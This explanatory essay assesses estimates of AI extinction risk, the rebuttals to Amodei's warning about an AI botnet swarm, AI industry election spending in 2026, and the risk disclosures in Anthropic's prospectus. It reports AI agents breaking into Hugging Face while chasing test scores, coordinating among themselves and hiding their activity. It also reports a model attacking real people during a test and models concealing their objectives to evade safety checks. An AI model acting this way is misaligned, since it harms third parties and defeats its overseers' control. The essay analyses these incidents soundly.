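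People can also read the same estimate as optimistic or alarming. In 2019 the researcher Rohin Shah said there was a 90% chance that AI would go well by default, which leaves a 10% chance of it going badly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptical arguments compiled by two critics of those arguments, lists his view among the reasons people give for thinking there is plenty of time.

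A scenario is a story with dates, such as *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It has two endings for 2030, one in which safety rules lead to a wonderful AI and one in which a race between countries ends with AI in control. The ending depends on a choice people make in the story, so a reader can't get a probability of disaster from it without first guessing what they will choose. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, dismisses *AI 2027* as speculative science fiction.

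Some people estimate the probability of a catastrophe by assigning a probability to each step in a scenario and multiplying. Five steps at 60% each come to about 8%. At 80% each they come to 33%, and at 40% each to 1%, so moderate disagreements about each step can lead to very different results. Sceptics like this method because the catastrophe doesn't happen if any step fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't answer an argument about extinction. A better reply is that there may be several routes to disaster, and blocking one leaves the others open.

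The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, thinks AI couldn't directly set off nuclear weapons because their command systems have strict safeguards. RAND explicitly assumes that officials will keep AI out of those systems. It also thinks AI could raise the risk of nuclear war indirectly, for example by persuading leaders with false information that an attack was coming.

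Capability tests measure what a model can do under set conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, and rates the tasks they complete by how long human experts need for them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with a fixed limit on how much text the model may process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's own. This is by far the most careful of the four kinds of figure, but it measures only hacking ability, so using it to estimate the probability of catastrophe again requires judgement.

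### Two claims from September 2026

When Hubinger backed Coxon's warning on 9 September, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". City AM reported that he considered the risk from current models low. He worried about AI that helps build more capable successors until one is superintelligent.

His figure therefore combines at least two guesses, the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2036 and the chance that it then kills everyone. He must put the second chance above 20% if he thinks arrival is 50% likely, or above about 11% if he thinks it is 90% likely. He published neither estimate, and didn't say whether the figure assumes that companies and governments continue as they are.

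Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quoted Hubinger's post correctly, but wrongly said that he had left Anthropic and that he expected a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. His estimate ran to 2036. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about current AI, argued on 10 September that AI will not kill everyone by 2030 (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He was answering Coxon, whose warning did run to the end of the decade. Marcus's argument about 2030 does not contradict Hubinger's estimate.

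In his essay of 12 September, Amodei made a nearer-term claim and gave no probability. He wrote that it was "my worry" that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and gave the accelerating rate of AI progress as his reason. His claim is about what a swarm could do, so it could be right even if no swarm ever took over the internet.

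### The replies

The Guardian published six claims about AI that month, including these two, along with replies. Marcus said that people shouldn't dismiss Amodei's fears or take them at face value. He called it absurd to think the whole internet is vulnerable. He said individual websites might go down, but he doubted that anyone could disable companies such as Cloudflare, Google or Amazon Web Services for long without a government's help. He also couldn't see how a takeover would happen without gross negligence by the AI companies.

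Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, called the claim strange nonsense, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into his employer's systems that summer. He blamed the break-in on poor human supervision and an enormous amount of computing power that only OpenAI had. Both causes could recur. His explanation suggests that an accidental swarm is less likely at a small company, but it is little help in judging the risk of another at a large one.

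Marcus supported his view with a finding from AISI. Moskovsky Komsomolets and UDN both reported that AISI had found Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, could *only* attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, described the model as "at least capable" of attacking such systems, which is a minimum and not a limit on what it could do.

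Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to finish it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore couldn't show whether Mythos would fail against a well-defended network, and AISI wrote that it couldn't say. In April, Marcus wrote in *Claude Mythos, evaluated* that he drew "a little bit of comfort" from AISI's caveat and hoped no critical infrastructure was still so weakly defended.

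The finding was also becoming outdated by September. In May, AISI had reported that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that the earlier version couldn't. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network yet, which had much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

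So Marcus's evidence no longer supports him, although the new result falls far short of Amodei's swarm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no human team was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

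The best objections to Amodei hold however good the models are at hacking. In *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet is a patchwork of networks with different equipment and software, and has "no central switch to flip". John Thickstun of Cornell pointed out that a swarm of AI agents would need scarce computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but AI agents need a model and a computer powerful enough to run it. If they use a commercial model, its owner can cut them off.

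These objections are stronger against Amodei's word "entire" than against the estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) recalled that in 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though no one had attacked anything. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack needn't reach the whole internet to be a disaster.

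Anthropic answered the objection about computing power in October. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported its claim that smaller models, which need less powerful machines, could already do many of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves from one computer to another. The models struggled to do the whole sequence reliably, and the experiments ran on a simplified test network. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". That seems fair, since the company presented partial success in a laboratory as a warning about the internet. But Anthropic also made a prediction that people will soon be able to check, which is that the smaller models could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving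 at their past rate.

### Could anyone prove a 10% risk wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argued in The Guardian's article that percentages for human extinction are inherently unscientific because nobody can falsify or verify them. She also complained that the people who make these claims don't explain concretely what a superintelligent AI would do. A source familiar with Anthropic's thinking conceded to the newspaper that the exact odds are probably unknown.

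Arithmetic supports much of her objection. A steady 10% risk of catastrophe per decade is about 1% a year, so one year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 relative to no risk. Someone who thought the two equally likely would lower their probability for the 10% risk from 50% to 49.7% after one such year, and only to 47% after ten. It would take about 285 such years to bring the ratio below 0.05, a threshold the hypothetical sensor in Memphis reached in 29 days.

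Hubinger's version is even harder to test this way because he doesn't think the risk is constant. He thinks today's models are fairly safe and the danger comes with superintelligence, so he would expect no catastrophe yet. Nobody would be left to check his forecast if the catastrophe did happen.

People on both sides treat years without a catastrophe as evidence anyway. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) did so in October for Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that opposes the AI industry. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* lists years of warnings about lost jobs, imminent danger and loss of control, and concludes, "None of that has come to pass." That is true of extinction, but the fact that it hasn't happened is almost no evidence about whether it will. The claim was no longer true of loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face more than two months earlier.

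But an argument for extinction has earlier steps, and people can check those. The table gives four predictions that bear on the warnings.

| Prediction | Made by | Date to check | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model released in 2026 will solve the hardest test network | AISI | End of 2026 | Wrong |
| Smaller models could have the abilities to copy themselves unaided | Anthropic | End of 2026 | Undecided |
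| A swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | Amodei | March to September 2027 | Undecided |
| Superintelligence will come in December 2028 at the earliest | AI Futures Project, as UDN reported in September | December 2028 | Replaced by earlier dates |

AISI's underestimate is the most informative, because AISI had spent five months building the network and had no product to sell. It had underestimated models before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat the revised trend as well. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecast dates earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, which gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

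An invented example shows how this affects a figure like Hubinger's. Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance to fast progress, meaning superintelligence by 2036, and a 15% chance that it would then kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of extinction. Suppose also that models had a 60% chance of solving AISI's network in 2026 if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 3, so their success should raise the reader's chance of fast progress from 40% to 67%, and the chance of extinction from 6% to 10%. The hacking test changes only the chance of fast progress, not the 15%, where Khlaaf's complaint is strongest.

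Evidence about how AI systems behave could change the second part, if people agreed in advance what would count. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from before the July incident, accuses the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, of refusing to agree. The essay points out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this by calling chatbots a noisy source of evidence. It's a good criticism, since a theory that good behaviour can't weaken shouldn't get support from bad behaviour either. But sceptics who count years of harmless conversations as evidence of safety must also count a swarm of agents hiding its activities as some evidence of danger.

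### Using the numbers in policy

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, makes the strongest published case for keeping estimates of catastrophe out of policy. It argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that policy should depend on probability. With about 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. An advocate who persuades a government to accept any probability above zero can therefore make almost any policy to prevent extinction look justified.

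The article's model of good practice is from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

The example is a good one, but it doesn't only support dropping the numbers. Bethe and his colleagues had equations for the thing they feared, and nobody has any for superintelligence. The people building the bomb also had to do the calculations themselves, before the test. If AI developers followed that precedent, they would have to show why their next system is safe before building it, which is more than most of the industry's critics in Congress have proposed.

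Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give the general reply: "'Hard to predict' is not equivalent to 'impossible to prepare for.'" A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and doing nothing is the right choice only if the risk is small or nothing would reduce it. It can avoid part of the difficulty by asking how large the risk would have to be for a particular measure to be worthwhile.

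Even a rough estimate of extinction risk can help decide which measures are worth their cost. A reporting rule that cost society as much as losing 100 lives a year, and cut the risk by 1% of its current level, would be justified if the risk were above one in 800,000 a year. A long pause in AI development that cut the risk by the same amount, but cost as much as losing 100,000 lives a year, would be justified if the risk were above one in 800 a year. Hubinger's estimate of about one in 100 a year would justify both measures, while an estimate of one in 10,000 would justify only the reporting rule.

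This method can't show how much a rule would reduce the risk. A rule that doesn't reduce it at all isn't worth having, however high the risk is, and an advocate can use a frightening estimate to promote a useless measure. Homeland Security News Wire is right to be wary of that. Officials would do better to spend less time on whether the risk is 1% or 10% and more on whether a proposed measure would change it.

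### The break-in at Hugging Face as evidence

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been looking for information about how their test would score them. In late August OpenAI disclosed more, and outside investigators it had brought in published a 91-page report. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* puts the number of agents at about 1,200, though it may be counting a larger group than Reuters, which reported nearly 700. The agents coordinated through message boards they set up for themselves, and they tried to cover up what they did.

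Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had also got into other organisations' systems four times, and Meta disclosed one such case. In July, during one of AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often wrongly reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and that models from other companies did similar things.

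Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage has no defined scale, so it is better to assess the warning step by step. The agents escaped, cooperated and hid their work, all of which sceptics could have called speculative a few years ago. But they did not keep what they had taken against a serious effort to remove them, they were not superintelligent, and they were pursuing a good score on a test that people had set. AP reported that some researchers object to the phrase "rogue AI" for that reason.

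Hugging Face's systems were just as badly compromised whether the agents were pursuing power or a good mark, so that objection matters less than it seems to. A goal set by people is reassuring if the agents stay within the limits that come with it, and these agents didn't. On the other hand, the incident happened in a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. It is strong evidence that leading companies couldn't reliably contain their own agents in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use, and weaker still about extinction.

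### Which rebuttals changed

Before July, the usual answer to warnings about losing control of AI was that it hadn't happened. In 2024, Representative Lofgren called such risks hypothetical. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. The summer's incidents don't contradict that statement, since none of them threatened the species. But AI agents did escape and attack strangers, so that risk is no longer hypothetical.

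Many critics then blamed negligence. Misra told AP that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the break-in an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, but his accusation of negligence does not favour the company.

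Misra and Guerrero-Saade may well be right that negligence was the cause, but that is a poor rebuttal to a warning about catastrophe. Marcus had said that he couldn't imagine a takeover without gross negligence by the AI companies. If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, one of the leading companies had been grossly negligent two months earlier. The charge of negligence does rebut the narrower claim that the models had become too clever for anyone to contain, because better security would have contained these ones.

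Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton sceptics who had argued that probabilities of such harms aren't meaningful, changed their views more than most. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a 13,000-word essay published in AI as Normal Technology, they agree that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they also write that keeping control of AI agents "is not a solved problem" and will get harder as the agents improve, and they end by describing how their views have changed. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they remain cautiously optimistic that people can manage AI with enough investment. Their reply gives critics more to check than any other, because it commits them to saying that control methods can keep up.

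Others accepted that the incident happened but disputed the predicted scale of harm. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative opinion piece, accepts that the AI "went rogue" but argues that most critical infrastructure has no physical connection to the internet. That argument is relevant to fears about nuclear plants, but it doesn't cover the airlines and hospitals that a bad software update disrupted in 2024. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei hadn't shown how the world would reach that point. His complaint was true of Amodei's essay, though Anthropic's October experiments have since weakened it slightly.

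Jensen Huang's position hardly changed. He runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, and he had described the risks as overblown. On 14 September, two weeks after the Hugging Face report, Trump phoned him in the middle of a podcast interview and the two agreed that there was excessive alarmism about AI, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Calling the risks overblown is incomplete without an estimate of their size. Huang could think that Hubinger's 10% should be 1%, or one in a million, which would lead to very different policies.

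The White House didn't soften its language either. Trump called an AI takeover a hoax that same day and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance said that Americans shouldn't "be scared of anything", but added that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly. Two weeks later Trump signed the safety accord with six AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with calling an AI takeover a hoax.

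## Advertising, advocacy groups and election money

Trump can reach millions of people with a post, but investors and companies usually have to pay to present their side of an argument about AI to voters. US law allows them to do this in several ways.

A *super PAC* may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and it must name its donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A social welfare group, called a *501(c)(4)* after its section of the tax code, is a non-profit that can campaign on political issues without naming its donors, so critics call its spending "dark money". A trade association such as CCIA is a non-profit that member companies fund through dues, and it doesn't have to publish what each member pays. Campaigns also draft form letters, which citizens send to lawmakers under their own names. A campaign site, such as the one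 Andreessen Horowitz ran against SB 1047, can gather thousands of letters, but if they are identical, a legislator can learn from them only how many people were willing to send one.

The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and dark-money groups before the 2026 midterms. The centre wants tighter limits on election money, and its total covers groups on both sides of the argument over regulation. It has also complained to the FEC about two AI super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, alleging that they put over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If so, their filings show which candidates the money supported but not who finally received it.

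### Leading the Future

American Mission and Think Big belong to Leading the Future, the largest AI network, which launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democrats who also speaks for the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that the network hoped to repeat Fairshake's 2024 success in helping to unseat a senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency.

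Moffatt and Vlasto said that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their network would be the counterforce. Reporters described the network as a response to warnings about AI as well as to proposed laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it would counter the case for regulation made by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another eminent AI researcher. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that one of the network's aims was to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity.

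Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), was mainly responsible for answering critics. In late 2025 it planned to spend "eight figures", meaning at least $10 million, by the spring on advertisements promoting a single federal rulebook in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Moffatt and Vlasto also promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation" of "ideological groups", calling the critics both wrong and biased without naming a specific claim.

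Build American AI also recruited social media influencers. WIRED (2026) obtained sample lines, one of which began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". The speaker was to add that Americans could lose their jobs and their children's personal data if China won. The message gives people something else to fear instead of rebutting any warning about AI, and presents it as something the speaker has just discovered. Influencers don't always say who is paying them, so viewers may not suspect that the message is sponsored.

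In 2026 the group turned to data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that it had about $50 million in cash and planned advertising, research and local organising. This time it conceded part of the complaint, praising Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for making data-centre companies pay for what they consume, although he had also paused new grid approvals pending an audit. This answers residents worried about electricity bills better than calling the worry a myth, provided the group goes on to support legislation that makes companies pay.

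At the same time, the group set up a new super PAC, Building the Future, and said it was focusing on issues rather than particular races. By 1 December Building the Future had spent $2.51 million, all of it to support one Senate candidate, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The tracker listed no receipts for the committee through 30 September, the last date its record covered, so voters who saw the advertisements in October couldn't use it to find out who had paid for them.

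### Public First

Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, gives money to three super PACs: Public First PAC; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. According to the Texas Tribune, the group's aims include preserving states' power to regulate AI, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities what they are doing.

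Anthropic is the main known backer of Public First Action, giving it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic doesn't allow the group to spend this money on elections, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But the group can use the money for its other work, which leaves more of its other funds for candidates.

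Public First also received $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The group, which campaigns for openness from AI companies, is therefore keeping some of its own large donors secret. The law allows both Public First and Build American AI to do this.

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, which has to name its donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president was funding the other network.

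The two networks differ less than one might expect from the money involved. An article that Rep. Lieu's office republished found that both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They disagree mainly over whether a federal standard should override state laws, and even there they partly overlap. People can hold either view on that question regardless of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

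Meta has its own committees, one of which it created partly to oppose state regulation of AI, according to KION. The anonymous tracker lists about $1.9 million in spending by these committees on state races in Texas and Illinois, and another $65 million in two committees that had remained inactive.

### What the advertisements said

Build American AI ran *issue advertising*, which promotes a policy or point of view. The super PACs mostly bought *candidate advertising*, which is meant to get someone elected or defeated, and much of it had nothing to do with AI.

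*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm told voters in Texas that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience, and none of these examples from either group mentioned AI.

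A few advertisements came closer to mentioning AI. One for Gober praised investment in technology to "defeat China", and one for another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, said she would advance "American innovation". The Texas Tribune connected the omission of AI to polls in which most voters distrusted the technology and didn't want data centres nearby. Advertisers who want a friendly legislator have little reason to raise a subject on which voters disagree with them.

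The main exception was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Leading the Future's side tied him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting him in 2022. One advertisement asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Public First's side replied that Bores, a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to hold the companies to account. News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes both.

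Neither advertisement gave voters any evidence about the danger. The attack on Bores even assumed that children need protecting from AI, and questioned only whether he was the person to do it. This was the race where the industry's critics and defenders spent most, and the defenders' message was about Bores's associates.

### What the totals count

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). This total is a fair measure of how hard the industry tried to influence who sits in Congress, but it gives little indication of how much the industry spent disputing AI risks.

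Sledge's analysis of federal filings allows a rough correction. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) on the Bores race. Almost everywhere else, their advertisements did not mention AI. Probably at most 42% of the primary money therefore paid for advertisements about AI, and part of that paid for messages in favour of regulation. However, the filings also undercount advertising about AI. They include the advertisements about "MAGA warriors" but omit most of Build American AI's issue advertising, which contained the arguments about AI.

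Adding up the filings also risks counting the same money twice. According to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, Leading the Future's super PAC received $75.98 million between its launch and 14 October 2026 and paid out $52.16 million. Of that, $47 million went to other committees, which then spent it on advertisements, while the super PAC bought none itself. Four people supplied nearly all the money it received: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Other backers, including the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, gave far less.

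The network had announced a much larger sum. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference is probably money that went straight to Build American AI, and some may have been pledges. Outsiders can't check this because the non-profit doesn't publish its donors.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But the filings Koltai examined in early November show only about $27.6 million moving from Public First's other branches to its two partisan super PACs. The remainder may include issue advertising, later gifts and support for outside committees. Until Public First publishes a breakdown,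 the $63 million is an interested party's own figure, like the other side's $140 million.

### The November results

Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million into the general election. A primary has fewer voters, many of whom don't know the candidates, so advertising can have more effect there. The table lists the closest general-election races that either network entered, as Sataua reported them, and the New York primary.

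| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | none listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | none listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
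| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | none listed | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | none listed | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| New York, 12th district, June primary | over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |

Across all races for Congress, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two contests still undecided when NDTV Profit counted, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed so many candidates in safe seats. If, hypothetically, a candidate in a safe seat had a 97% chance of winning with the network's money and a 96% chance without it, a win would have a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which is almost no evidence that the money helped.

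Graham's defeat is weak evidence that the money hurt. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, did use the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". But Building the Future began supporting Graham in the last weeks, when her seat already looked to be in danger, and Democrats were winning in Republican territory across the country. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Carson concluded from Graham's loss that "being pro-data center can't help you". By the same reasoning, Singer's loss in Florida, where Public First outspent its rival by more than three to one, would show that Public First's support can't help either.

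Leading the Future's best claim to a victory is the defeat of Bores, but Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side. The winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so New York Democrats weren't choosing between a candidate who worried about AI and one who didn't. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that Leading the Future's silence after the vote showed it knew it hadn't been responsible, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That is speculation, since the group might simply have wanted to avoid publicity for an unpopular cause.

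Votes on data centres are more useful because they asked about one thing. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Places that hold such votes tend to have organised opponents already, so the result overstates national opposition. Still, if the industry's campaigns had changed many minds about data centres, the industry should have won a few more of those votes. Sherrod Brown and Rebecca Cooke also won seats in Congress after using voters' unease about data centres against Republicans in Ohio and Wisconsin, two of the three states where Build American AI began its campaign. These results don't show what voters think about extinction or about chatbots and suicide, which weren't on the ballot.

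In May 2026 Leading the Future published a survey in which 52% of registered voters expected AI to have a positive effect and 36% a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The questions and samples differed, and the attack on Hugging Face came between the two polls, so the difference in results can't show what effect the advertising had. It is still a reason to be careful with a poll from a group that was trying to make people more optimistic about AI.

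Some donors seem to have decided the spending was a mistake. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Conway said he wouldn't give again. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The money could still affect legislation. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that the super PACs were choosing "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them, not trying to convert anyone. This doesn't always work. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, who studies money in politics, said that legislators may also be afraid to anger an industry that can spend against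 them next time, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry could therefore block it with the support of 41 senators, without persuading the public that AI is safe.

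## When a rebuttal conflicts with the speaker's own records

The law requires companies that sell shares or release powerful AI models to put some information in writing, even when it doesn't help them. Governments also leave records in their orders and rules. Readers can therefore easily check a rebuttal against what the same company or government has filed, ordered or told investors.

A rebuttal contradicts the speaker's own record only if both cover the same risk, product and period. Many apparent contradictions disappear once this is checked. Those that remain are good evidence, because both texts come from the speaker.

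### What companies have to write down

Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), three partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that regulators and investors can now check their public statements against a growing number of compliance records. The table lists the main records.

| Record | Source of the duty | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Anyone |
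| Transparency report, due by a new model's release | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anyone |
| Description of training data | California's AB 2013 | Anyone |
| Report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, usually every three months | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials |
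| Quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk | Connecticut's SB 5 | The company's officers and directors |
| Prospectus for a first share sale (Form S-1) | Federal securities law | Anyone |

Outsiders can't read the records that would settle most arguments. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. A reporter who wants to check a company's claim that nothing serious has happened can read the company's safety framework but not its incident reports, unless a lawsuit makes them public.

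### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its S-1, the filing for its IPO, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. The "risk factors" section, which describes risks to shareholders, fills 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives the length of Anthropic's section as 69,800 words and Meta's as 15,600.

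Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its more specific warning that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they do what people intend "may decline". Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe.

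This is compatible with the spokesperson's reply to Coxon in September about "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". But readers of that reply alone would not have guessed that Anthropic's lawyers were about to warn investors about concealment.

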